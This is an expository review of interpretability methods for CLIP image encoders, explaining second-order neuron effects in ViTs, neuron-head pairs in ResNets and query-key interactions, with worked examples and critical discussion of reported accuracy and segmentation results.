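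ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, which Gandelsman and colleagues number from 0 to 11, and each layer has 12 heads. A neuron in layer 9 has 24 heads in the layers after it, so its second-order effect combines at most 24 fixed directions in a 512-dimensional image-text space. A neuron in layer 11 has no later heads, so it has no second-order effect.

The attention weights in the formula make a large difference. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of term for each patch's whole vector instead of one neuron's part of it. They averaged the terms from the last layer of a ViT-B/16 over the patches inside an annotated box and compared the result with class names. The closest name was correct for 43.1 percent of boxes in COCO, but for only 8.4 percent when they left out the attention weights and 11.3 percent when they used the patches' final vectors instead of the terms. A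 patch's content is therefore much easier to match with text in the form the heads pass to the class token.

### An example with two patches and two heads

Suppose that an image has two patches and that two later heads, A and B, attend only to these patches. Their attention weights and fixed vectors for one neuron are:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on patch 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight on patch 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
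| Fixed vector $P\,W_{VO}\,w$ | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.2) |

The neuron has an activation of 4 on patch 1 and 0 on patch 2. Head A's weighted activation is 0.75 × 4 = 3, and head B's is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The second-order effect is

$$3\,(0.2,\,0.4)+1\,(0.4,\,-0.2)=(1,\,1)$$

The earlier text vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "piggy bank", and subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.2, 0.6). The neuron therefore adds 0.4 to the margin in favour of "dog", before division by the length of the image vector.

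Suppose the object is on patch 2 instead, so the activations are 0 and 4, and the attention weights stay the same. The weighted activations are 1 and 3, and the effect becomes (1.4, −0.2). This adds −0.4 to the margin, so the neuron now favours "piggy bank" by the same amount. Its activation and output weights are the same in both images, but the heads combine them differently. If the object stays on patch 1 and the activation falls from 4 to 2, the effect shrinks to (0.5, 0.5) and keeps its direction.

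### Why these effects add up

Second-order effects are additive when the attention weights are fixed because each neuron has its own term in the formula, so the second difference is always zero. This is true by construction and is not a finding about CLIP. "Second-order" here refers to the number of steps on a path, whereas in the second-order attributions of Moeller and colleagues it refers to second derivatives, which do measure interactions.

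In the full network, other neurons can change the attention weights. Suppose removing a second neuron swaps head A's weights, so that the head puts 0.25 on patch 1 and 0.75 on patch 2. For the image with the object on patch 1, the first neuron's effect changes from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.2), and its contribution to the margin falls from 0.4 to 0. This change is a true interaction between the two neurons. The formula gives the correct path contribution both with and without the second neuron, but it doesn't attribute the difference to that neuron.

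Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore neurons' effects on queries and keys. They also leave out dependencies between neurons. For example, a neuron that writes towards "dog" may stay inactive because another neuron writes towards "frog". Nor do they include longer additive routes, such as one in which one head moves a neuron's contribution from one patch to another and a second head moves it to the class token.

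Layer normalisation is another reason why effects in the full network do not simply add. For each vector $z$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every neuron that writes to $z$ affects $\sigma$, and so affects how much the contributions of all the others are scaled.

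As in their work on attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues remove this dependence by taking $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the ordinary run and treating them as fixed. The factor $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ then multiplies the neuron's vector, once before the later head and once before the projection. Because $\sigma$ is a single number for each position, it changes the strength of a path but not its direction. The remaining terms, with $\mu$ and $\beta$, don't belong to any particular neuron, so Gandelsman and colleagues split them equally among all the neurons that could contribute. The equal split is arbitrary, but most of these terms are constant across images, so they make no difference when an experiment replaces effects with their averages.

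### Which layers and images matter

In their main experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and computed each neuron's average second-order effect over about 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set. They then replaced the effects of all 3,072 neurons in one layer with these averages and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set.

Accuracy fell most when the second-order effects of neurons in layers 8, 9 and 10 were replaced. Replacing these effects for layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6 percent, compared with 52.3 percent when the layer's activations were replaced and later layers could respond. The heads with the largest direct effects are in layers 9 to 11, so the most important neurons come just before them. Neurons in early layers also precede these heads, but replacing their second-order effects made much less difference. They presumably affect the output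 mainly through longer routes, by shaping what the middle layers compute. A list of second-order effects would therefore understate the importance of early neurons.

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger model, ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, using a tenth of the validation images. The largest drop was smaller than in ViT-B/32, and the drops were spread over more layers, so no single layer's neurons account for as much of the prediction. Testing all the layers took five days on one A100 GPU.

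They next tested how many images each neuron matters for. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was large and used the average everywhere else, but dropped significantly when they used the average only on the 100 images where the effect was largest. They concluded that a neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2 percent of images. The pattern was the same in layers 8 to 10 on ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

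A neuron that has a significant effect on only 2% of ImageNet validation images can still respond to several unrelated things, because 2% is as many images as 20 of the dataset's 1,000 classes contain. At this rate, on average at most about 61 of a layer's 3,072 neurons have a significant effect on a given image. That is few enough to list, but too many to attribute a prediction to any one of them.

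The first half of this test is convincing because it removes the small effects of all neurons in a layer together. If many small effects added up to something important, accuracy would have fallen. The test is weaker evidence about the large effects, because it doesn't show that each one matters on the image where it occurs.

### One direction per neuron

A neuron's second-order effect can point in different directions on different images, as in the example. Gandelsman and colleagues found that they could nevertheless approximate it by a single direction $r$:

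$$\phi(I)\approx x(I)\,r+b$$

The vector $r$ is the first principal component of the neuron's effects on the images where those effects are largest, which is the direction along which they vary most. The vector $b$ is the average effect, and the number $x(I)$ is how far the effect on image $I$ extends along $r$. The approximation would not be exact for the three effects in the example, (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.4, −0.2), because they don't lie on one line. It works well if the later heads carry a neuron's contribution in similar proportions on every image, or if their fixed vectors point in similar directions.

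When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with this approximation, the loss of accuracy was negligible. This held for every layer of ViT-B/32, for ViT-L/14, and when they used a different set of images to find the directions. The test is demanding for layer 9, where replacing the effects with plain averages greatly reduced accuracy, but almost uninformative for layers where even the averages do little harm.

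But in layer 9 the first principal component explains only 48.2 percent of the variance of a neuron's second-order effect. About half of the variation between images is therefore in other directions, yet accuracy stays high without it. This may be because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so errors that affect all classes equally do not change the prediction. Errors may also partly cancel across neurons. Suppose that 60 neurons each contribute one unit in a shared direction and that each approximation has an error of one unit in a random direction. The contributions add up to 60 units, but the errors add up to only about $\sqrt{60}$, or 8, which is 13 percent of the total.

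The experiment therefore supports the approximation more strongly for a layer's total than for one neuron on one image. Anyone explaining a single prediction in terms of a few neurons should use the full effect $\phi(I)$, which requires no extra encoder runs, and check how much of it lies along $r$.

For indirect effects, the first component explains only 11.0 percent of the variance. Gandelsman and colleagues present this difference as an advantage of second-order effects, but part of it follows from how the two effects are defined. The second-order effect of a layer-9 neuron can vary in at most 24 main directions, one for each later head. An indirect effect can vary in all 512 directions because it also includes everything the later MLPs do.

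A single direction per neuron works less well in CLIP's ResNets. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* applies the same approximation to neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x16, summing each neuron's contributions through all heads of the attention pooling layer. ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 percent with one direction per neuron, and bringing it back to 70.0 percent required four. Different heads evidently pass on different parts of what a neuron represents.

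### From a direction to words

To put $r$ into words, Gandelsman and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of the vectors of a few texts $t_j$, chosen from a large pool:

$$r\approx\sum_j c_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts in rounds. It first picks the text whose vector best matches $r$, positively or negatively, and gives that vector the weight that brings it closest to $r$. In each later round, it picks the text that best matches the part of $r$ still unexplained, then recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far.

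For example, let $r$ be (1, 1) and let the pool contain only "dog", (0.8, 0.6), and "piggy bank", (1, 0). "Dog" is chosen first, with weight 1.4, because its inner product with $r$ is 1.4 and that of "piggy bank" is 1.0. The remainder is (−0.12, 0.16). Adding "piggy bank" and recalculating gives weights of 1.67 for "dog" and −0.33 for "piggy bank", which reproduce $r$ exactly. The negative weight only corrects for an excess of "dog". The neuron does not write away from "piggy bank", since the inner product of $r$ with that text is positive.

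Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools of text: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions. For the descriptions, they asked ChatGPT to list 40 characteristics of typical images of each ImageNet class without naming the class. They used 4 to 128 texts per neuron and tested these texts by rebuilding the effects of all layer-9 neurons from them. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to that of the original model. The image descriptions did better than single words with few texts per neuron, but this advantage disappeared with more.

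These are the four leading texts for some layer-9 neurons, with a minus sign for negative weights and the image descriptions shortened:

| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; people in extreme weather; − a bucket on a construction site; a holiday service |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish; candies in glass containers; − lifeboat equipment; a melting popsicle |
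| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a celebrity caricature; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 974 | runners, races, − dolphin, expiration | − a race; − a running dog; − a fishing competition; a hammerhead shark with other sea creatures |

Neuron 4 is easy to summarise as snow and winter, but neuron 2914 pushes the output towards both yachts and cars, and the images it affects most show both boats and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues take neurons like 2914 as evidence that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. The mixture was even clearer in the top 50 images than in the top 10. They also used such overlaps to generate images that mislead CLIP.

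The two lists for neuron 974 seem to contradict each other. The word list has positive weights for "runners" and "races", but the other list has a negative weight for a photograph taken during a race. As in the piggy bank example, a weight depends on which other texts the method has chosen, so its sign alone doesn't reliably show whether $r$ points toward or away from a text. The inner product of $r$ with the text vector measures this directly.

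Matching pursuit can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is, because it chooses each text to fit what the earlier texts leave unexplained, even if it is unrelated to them. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, found this problem when they described the output directions of attention heads in a ViT-L/14. They used a version of the method that allows only positive weights and had a language model rate how well the chosen concepts went together. The concepts reproduced the directions well but were often unrelated to each other, even when only five were chosen.

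The remedy is to give a bonus to concepts that resemble those already on the list. This produced more coherent lists that still matched the directions closely, so an incoherent list is weak evidence of polysemanticity unless the images show the same concepts, as they do for neuron 2914. But if a neuron responds to both boats and cars, the bonus could keep one of them off the list.

Accuracy approaches the original with 128 texts per neuron, but a reader sees only the top four. In a 512-dimensional space, 128 well-chosen vectors can approximate many directions, whatever the texts mean. In earlier work on attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues included a pool of random vectors as a control, and image descriptions did better at every size. For neurons, they compared only pools of real text, so it is unclear how much of the fit at 128 texts comes from the meaning of the words.

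Gentile and colleagues' results also confirm that accuracy is not very sensitive to reconstruction errors. None of the methods they compared could reproduce all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts per direction. Yet replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

Gandelsman and colleagues also checked more directly whether the words fit individual images. For each of several images, they selected the layer-9 neurons whose effects were in the top 2 percent of their usual range, which gave 29 to 59 neurons per image. They then added up these neurons' word weights, scaling each neuron's weights by the size of its effect. The ten highest-scoring words were related to the objects and places shown. In each case, the top word came from the lists of only one or two neurons. This is encouraging for explanations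 that name single neurons, though it rests on a handful of examples.

### Finding objects in images

Gandelsman and colleagues also use the directions to segment images, marking where an object is. Given a class name, they select the 200 neurons from layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 whose directions $r$ have the largest absolute inner product with the name's text vector. They average these neurons' activations at each patch and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1. Values above 0.5 count as the object, and the rest as background.

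They tested this on ImageNet-Segmentation, which contains 4,276 images from 445 categories with the outline of the object marked. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on the correct side of the outline. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and the true region by their combined area, and averages the result for object and background. The scores were:

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
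|---|---|---|
| Second-order neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| TextSpan | 76.5 | 58.1 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 |

The TextSpan row uses the patches' direct contributions from the earlier work on attention heads. Its heatmaps tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object, whereas the neurons' heatmaps cover more of the object.

The lead over TextSpan is small, and scores for the same method can differ by much more between papers. For the method of *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Gandelsman and colleagues report an mIoU of 49.1, but Helbling, Meral and colleagues list 61.95 on the same dataset in *ConceptAttention* (2025). That is higher than the 59.0 of the second-order neurons, so the ranking holds only within one experimental set-up. Helbling and colleagues' own method reached 71.04 with features from Flux, an image-generation model.

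The segmentation test provides some independent support for the neurons' directions, because the outlines were not used to find them. If $r$ had little to do with what a neuron responds to, the 200 selected neurons would not be active mainly on the named object. But the heatmap uses only the neurons' activations, not the later heads' attention weights. The test therefore checks whether the directions pick out suitable groups of neurons, without checking whether the formula gives the right size for any one neuron's effect.

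## Pairs of one neuron and one attention head in ResNet encoders

The second-order formula works because a ViT's residual stream is a plain sum. CLIP's ResNets apply a ReLU after every addition, so their residual stream is not a plain sum.

Suppose a channel holds 3 at some position and the next block adds −2. The ReLU then outputs 1. It would output 3 without the −2, and 0 without the 3, whether or not the −2 was there. The second difference is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2, so the two contributions interact. In a ViT they would add up to 1. RN50x16, the second-largest of OpenAI's five ResNets, has 40 blocks, so a contribution from an early block passes through dozens of these ReLUs.

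*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) avoids the problem by starting the decomposition after the last ReLU. Only the attention pooling layer lies between that point and the image vector, and its output is an exact sum once the attention weights are known.

### From the last layer to the image vector

The encoder's pooling layer, defined in the file *modified resnet*, arranges the positions of the feature map in a sequence, puts their average at the front as position 0, and adds a learned position vector to each. The heads then compute queries, keys and values, and the layer returns only the result at position 0, which serves as the class token. The layer has no layer normalisation, so there is no scale factor to hold fixed, unlike in a ViT.

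Each head $h$ contributes $\sum_i a_i^h z_i W_{VO}^h$ to the image vector, where $z_i$ is the vector of all neurons' activations at position $i$ and $W_{VO}^h$ has one row per neuron. Multiplying a vector by a matrix means weighting each row by the matching entry of the vector:

$$z_i W_{VO}^{h}=\sum_{n} z_i^{n}\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_i^n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ alone, a single number, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the neuron's row. (The paper prints the whole vector $z_i$ on the right-hand side as well, but the step needs the single activation.) Inserting this and changing the order of the sums gives

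$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i}a_i^{h}(I)\,z_i^{n}(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

The layer's bias terms add one more vector, which is the same for every image. Each term of the double sum corresponds to one neuron-head pair. RN50x16 has 3,072 neurons in its last layer and 48 heads, so there are 147,456 pairs.

In the earlier example with two heads, the split shows that the neuron's 0.4 in favour of "dog" is the sum of 0.6 through head A and −0.2 through head B. With the object on the other patch, its −0.4 is the sum of 0.2 through head A and −0.6 through head B.

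As in the ViT, the terms are additive only because the formula treats the attention weights as fixed. The last-layer neurons also determine the queries and keys used to compute those weights. These neurons can't change each other's activations, so they interact only through the attention weights and the length of the image vector.

### How many directions one neuron needs

A pair's contributions lie along the same line for every image, because the pair's row is fixed and the bracket in the formula is a single number. Bu and Gandelsman nevertheless present this as an experimental finding. They recorded the contributions of all pairs on 1,000 images from ImageNet's test set, took the first principal component of each pair's 50 largest contributions, and rebuilt the image vectors of the validation set from these directions. Accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent, as follows from the formula, so the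 test mainly confirms that the calculation was correct.

The results for whole neurons are more informative, because a neuron's total over all heads can point in different directions on different images. Bu and Gandelsman rebuilt these totals from one to four principal components per neuron, and repeated the test with up to three on the larger RN50x64:

| Image vector rebuilt from | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
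|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per pair | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0 | – |

Using a single direction per neuron lowers accuracy by 3.8 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger one. Pairs have an advantage in this comparison because one direction per pair amounts to 48 directions per neuron in RN50x16. Four directions per neuron recover most of the loss, so a neuron's output varies far less than 48 heads would allow. For a short description of a neuron, three or four directions may be a better compromise than 48 pairs.

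### A fixed set of important pairs

Bu and Gandelsman also tested how many pairs the classifier needs. They ranked all pairs by the size of their largest contributions over the 1,000 images, kept the top 20 percent, and replaced the contributions of the rest with averages. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5 percent. They kept the same pairs for every image, so for most pairs, differences in contribution between images matter little for classification.

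Even so, 20 percent is about 29,500 pairs. Explaining a single prediction would require knowing how many of them matter for that image, which the experiment doesn't show.

In the same test, keeping the top 10 percent of whole neurons gave accuracy nearly 38 points lower than keeping the top 10 percent of pairs. Both methods keep about 14,700 terms of the double sum, but choosing a neuron means keeping all 48 of its terms, one for each head. Choosing terms individually should do at least as well, so some advantage for pairs was expected. A gap this large suggests that the same neuron matters a great deal through some heads and hardly at all through others.

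Accuracy was even lower when Bu and Gandelsman averaged the neurons' activations instead of their contributions. Changing an activation also changes the attention weights, so interactions may account for part of the extra drop in accuracy.

### Neuron 624 and head 21

To describe the pairs in words, Bu and Gandelsman applied orthogonal matching pursuit, as in the ViT work, with the 30,000 most common English words as the pool. With 64 words each, the pairs' directions gave higher accuracy than the neurons' did. The leading words for three neurons and one pair of each are below, with a minus sign for negative weights:

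| Component | Leading words | Images with the largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 624 | wings, butterfly, kite | butterflies |
| Neuron 624 with head 21 | butterfly, − roses, grizzlies | butterflies on clothing |
| Neuron 2384 | kobe, − alfa, redmond | routers |
| Neuron 2384 with head 35 | routers, − tutorials, − spur | routers |
| Neuron 1300 | smileys, masterpieces, affiliated | people |
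| Neuron 1300 with head 46 | cnn, − cto, − varsity | people |

For neuron 2384, the pair's first word names what the images show, but none of the neuron's own three words does. The words for the third pair fit its images poorly. Bu and Gandelsman picked the butterfly pair because, of all pairs, its direction is closest to the word "butterfly", so it is a favourable case. They chose the other two from four random pairs.

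The top images for a pair resemble those of its neuron, not those of its head. TextSpan's words for head 21, for example, are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which are unrelated to butterflies. The resemblance to the neuron follows from the formula, in which a pair contributes only at positions where its neuron is active, apart from a small part due to the position vectors. The head can only strengthen or weaken that contribution by attending more or less to the positions where the neuron is active.

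Suppose neuron 624 has an activation of 8 at one position in each of two photographs, one of a butterfly on a flower and one of a butterfly printed on a shirt. If head 21 gives that position a weight of 0.05 in the flower photograph and 0.4 in the shirt photograph, the pair's strength is 0.4 for the flower and 3.2 for the shirt. The pair's top images would then include the shirt but not the flower, although the neuron's activation is the same in both.

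This also explains a pair that Bu and Gandelsman found hard to label. The pair's word list contains nothing about clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The words describe the fixed direction in which the pair writes. The restriction to clothing comes from when the pair is strong, which depends on the head's attention. On a photograph of the shirt, the pair therefore pushes the image vector towards "butterfly", and citing it as the reason CLIP chose a class such as "T-shirt" would be a mistake.

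Since the word lists miss such sub-concepts, Bu and Gandelsman looked for them in the images. They randomly selected six of thirty neurons whose directions closely matched an English word. ChatGPT compared each neuron's top images with those of its pairs, decided whether each pair showed a narrower concept, and described it. Bu and Gandelsman then inspected about 5 of the 48 pairs per neuron, guided by these descriptions.

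Several sub-concepts were found for each of the six neurons. But six neurons are only 0.2 percent of the layer, and the starting pool favoured neurons with a clear meaning. The experiment also had no control, such as measuring how often the language model reports a sub-concept for images drawn at random from the neuron's top images. A language model may find a common theme in almost any small selection of butterfly pictures.

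### Polysemantic pairs

If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, pairing it with a head separates them only if the head attends mainly to one of them. Many pairs should therefore keep their neuron's mixture of meanings. Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that pairs remain polysemantic, and even the butterfly pair's top ten images include one that doesn't fit.

To compare pairs with neurons, they took the ten images with the largest contributions for each component, scaled the ten image vectors to length 1, and computed their inertia, which is the total squared distance of the vectors from their average. Inertia is 0 if all ten vectors are identical and 9 if they are all perpendicular to each other, so a low value means the images are alike.

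Far more pairs than neurons had low inertia, but this is weak evidence because there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons. Even if pairs and neurons had the same distribution of inertia, 48 times as many pairs would have low inertia. The relevant comparison is between the proportions of pairs and neurons with low inertia, or between each neuron and its own pairs.

The choice of images also makes the measure less precise. The 1,000 test images contain on average one image per ImageNet class, so even a neuron that responded only to one class would have about nine unrelated images in its top ten.

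### Segmentation

Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to label every part of an image on PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with many kinds of object. For each class name $t$, they selected the set $T_k$ of the $k$ pairs whose directions are closest to the name's text vector. The score of the class at position $i$ is then

$$S_t(i)=\sum_{(n,h)\in T_k} z_i^{n}\,\big\langle r_i^{h},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\big\rangle$$

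The first factor is the neuron's activation at that position. The second is how well $r_i^h$, the head's total contribution from that position, matches the class name. Multiplying the two suppresses errors that occur in only one factor. For example, in an image with a dog and a cat, the neuron maps for "dog" highlighted the cat.

The measure was mIoU, here averaged over classes. All ResNet results are for RN50x16:

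| Method | Encoder | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | ResNet | 16.5 |
| Attention with queries compared to queries and keys to keys | ResNet | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | ResNet | 22.8 |
| Head maps only | ResNet | 24.7 |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | ResNet | 26.2 |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1 |

The head maps alone beat the earlier methods for ResNets, and the neurons add only 1.5 points. The best result also required 20,000 pairs per class, about 14 percent of all pairs. With the 100 best-matching pairs, the score was 20.0. If each class depended on a few pairs with clear labels, the small set should have done better, as Bu and Gandelsman expected.

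The score also does not use the pairs' actual contributions. In the exact sum, neuron $n$ contributes to the output of head $h$ through its own row, but $r_i^h$ adds up all neurons at the position. The pairs only determine which neuron map to multiply with which head map. The test therefore supports the pairs' text labels more than the size of any pair's effect.

Part of the gap to the ViT comes from resolution, because the ResNet shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each dimension, compared with 16 for ViT-B/16. The method also matters. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, MaskCLIP with ViT-B/16 reached 26.4 on PASCAL Context's 59 classes, compared with 9.2 for unmodified CLIP. MaskCLIP's score is close to the pairs' result on the ResNet. ViT methods have since improved. *OV-Stitcher* (2026), which combines local and global context in the attention layers, beat the previous best training-free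 method by about 2 points on average across several benchmarks.

### Tracking concepts in a dataset

The second application needs far fewer pairs. Bu and Gandelsman tested whether they could use pairs to track how cars changed across the model years in Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs. For a concept such as "yellow", they selected the five pairs whose directions best matched the word and divided the size of the pairs' contributions by the size of the whole image vector. They then compared this ratio with the true share of yellow cars in each year.

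The two followed similar trends. Bu and Gandelsman report average point-biserial correlations (between a yes-or-no label and a number) of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Running the encoder once per image gives the contributions of all pairs, so the same run could be used for thousands of other concepts.

These correlations are high for five components out of 147,456, and they suggest that the labels of the best-matching pairs are often right. But they cover only two concepts, and CLIP can estimate whether a car is yellow by comparing the whole image vector with the text. Without that comparison as a baseline, it is unclear whether the pairs give better estimates or only show where in the network the information is.

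### The contrast with ViT neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron preserved almost all of the accuracy in ViT-B/32. Bu and Gandelsman contrast their ResNet result with this one, but the ResNet experiment was stricter. The ViT experiment approximated the effects of one layer at a time and left the rest of the image vector exact. In the ResNet, the last layer's contributions make up the whole image vector except for a constant, so the experiment approximated everything at once. A closer comparison would approximate the ViT's layers 8, 9 and 10 together.

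ViT neurons are not strictly one-dimensional either, so the two kinds of encoder may differ less in their need for several directions than the accuracies suggest. There may still be a real difference, because a ResNet gathers all its information in a single pooling layer. That layer has 48 heads in RN50x16, whereas only the 12 heads of layer 11 follow a layer 10 neuron in ViT-B/32.

A neuron's contribution can also be split by head in a ViT, because the second-order formula already has one fixed vector for each pair of a neuron and a later head. ViT-B/32 has about 2.4 million of these pairs. The split would be most useful for neurons whose contributions through different heads favour different classes, because the neuron's total contribution doesn't show this.

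Gentile and colleagues divide the heads of a ViT-L/14 more finely by applying singular value decomposition to each head's value-output matrix. This yields up to 64 pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a strength. The leading output direction of one head in the last layer matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", which is narrower than a label such as "colours" for a whole head. A neuron's fixed vector through such a head is a weighted sum of the head's output directions, with weights that depend on how well the neuron's output vector aligns with each input direction. Combining the two methods could therefore show which part of a head a neuron acts through.

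*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) introduces HONES, which first identifies the attention heads relevant to a task and then ranks MLP neurons by their contributions in relation to those heads. Scaling the top neurons improved two vision-language models across four tasks. These are multi-task models rather than zero-shot classifiers like CLIP, but HONES also assumes that a neuron's importance depends on the heads it works through.

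### Earlier layers of the ResNet

The exact sum starts at the output of the last block, so it doesn't explain why those 3,072 neurons were active. For a single image, researchers could extend the sum backwards by recording which ReLUs were active and holding that pattern fixed, as the formula does with the attention weights. The computation from an early neuron to the image vector would then be linear, so the contributions would add up again.

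But an early neuron would no longer have a fixed direction for each head, because different images activate different ReLUs, so the neuron's contribution reaches different last-layer neurons. Removing a neuron can also switch later ReLUs on or off, as in the example with 3 and −2. The sum would correctly decompose the intact network's image vector, but it could be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a neuron.

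## How neurons change where attention goes

The second-order formula for ViTs and the neuron-head pairs of the ResNets both treat the attention weights as fixed. But each head computes those weights from vectors that neurons contribute to. A neuron can therefore also affect the image vector by making a head take more from one patch and less from the others, an effect that neither formula includes.

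### The attention score as a sum over pairs of neurons

Before a head computes its weights, it gives each position $i$ a score, the inner product of the class token's query and that position's key:

$$s_i=\frac{(W_Q z_0)^\top (W_K z_i)}{\sqrt d}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed matrices and $d$ is the length of the query, which is 64 in ViT-B/32. Leaving layer normalisation aside for the moment, $z_0$ is a sum that includes a term $p_0^m w^m$ for every earlier neuron $m$, and $z_i$ includes a term $p_i^n w^n$ for every earlier neuron $n$. Multiplying out gives

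$$s_i=\sum_m\sum_n p_0^m\,p_i^n\,c_{mn}+\text{other terms},\qquad c_{mn}=\frac{(W_Q w^m)^\top (W_K w^n)}{\sqrt d}$$

The number $c_{mn}$ depends only on the model's weights. It is large when the query the head makes from one neuron's output vector matches the key it makes from the other's. The remaining terms involve the rest of the residual stream, such as the patches' initial vectors, position vectors, earlier heads' outputs and biases. A head in layer 10 of ViT-B/32 has 30,720 neurons before it, so the double sum has about 944 million terms for each position.

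Each of these terms is the product of two activations, so it is a true interaction and its size depends on the baselines. Removing neurons $m$ and $n$ at every position removes both this term and the reverse one, in which $n$ acts at the class token and $m$ at the patch.

In a small example, a head attends to two patches. Neuron A adds (1.5, 0) to the class token's query, neuron B adds (2, 0) to the key of patch 1, and nothing else contributes to the queries and keys. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt d$, the results are:

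| Neurons present | Score of patch 1 | Score of patch 2 | Weight on patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

Suppose a third neuron, C, has an activation of 4 on patch 1, and the head carries its contribution along the vector (0.2, 0.4). Each unit of activation carried along this vector adds 0.2 to the margin of "dog" over "piggy bank", before weighting by attention. C then adds 0.40 to the margin when patch 1 has a weight of 0.50, and 0.76 when it has a weight of 0.95. A and B together raise the margin by 0.36, although neither changes it alone. If the head's values carry nothing from A and B, the second-order formula attributes the whole 0.76 to C and zero to A and B.

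Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the same expansion to a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons. In one example, the text mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Holding attention fixed showed only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The expansion showed that the relevant heads attended to "Sally" because it was a name, and especially because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature only in those heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

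### Softmax and layer normalisation

The softmax turns scores into weights:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

This step creates interactions even between neurons whose effects on the score are additive. If two neurons each add 3 to the score of patch 1, the weight on that patch rises from 0.50 to 0.95 with either neuron alone and to 0.998 with both. The second difference is about −0.41, a strong redundancy.

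The denominator includes every position, so a neuron that raises the score of patch 2 lowers the weight on patch 1, which reduces the contribution of every neuron active there. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, explaining why a head attends to one position may therefore require explaining why it does not attend to others. However, terms that are the same at every position cancel out. For example, a class-token neuron paired with the key bias changes all the scores equally, so it does not affect the weights.

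Layer normalisation also makes the neurons' effects depend on one another. The head computes queries and keys from normalised vectors, so one neuron can shrink what all the others contribute to them. If the entries of a patch's vector have a standard deviation of 1 and one neuron adds an unrelated vector with a standard deviation of 10, normalisation shrinks everything else at that patch to about a tenth of its former size. The normalised vector has the same length as before, but it points almost entirely in the neuron's direction, so the key depends little on what the patch shows.

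Measurements in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggest that the normalisation before attention matters, because it reduces the similarity between the class token and the patches to nearly zero.

### Measurements of queries and keys in CLIP-style models

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, split the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ of each head into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$. A head in a ViT-B has at most 64 such pairs. With $u_k$ and $v_k$ for the two directions, the coefficient for two neurons is

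$$c_{mn}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top w^m)(v_k^\top w^n)$$

The hundreds of millions of neuron pairs therefore act through a few dozen channels. Pan and colleagues applied the method to 16 ViTs, including CLIP. In most models, patches attended mainly to similar patches in early layers and more to the background and other objects in later layers. Pan and colleagues did not relate the directions to individual neurons.

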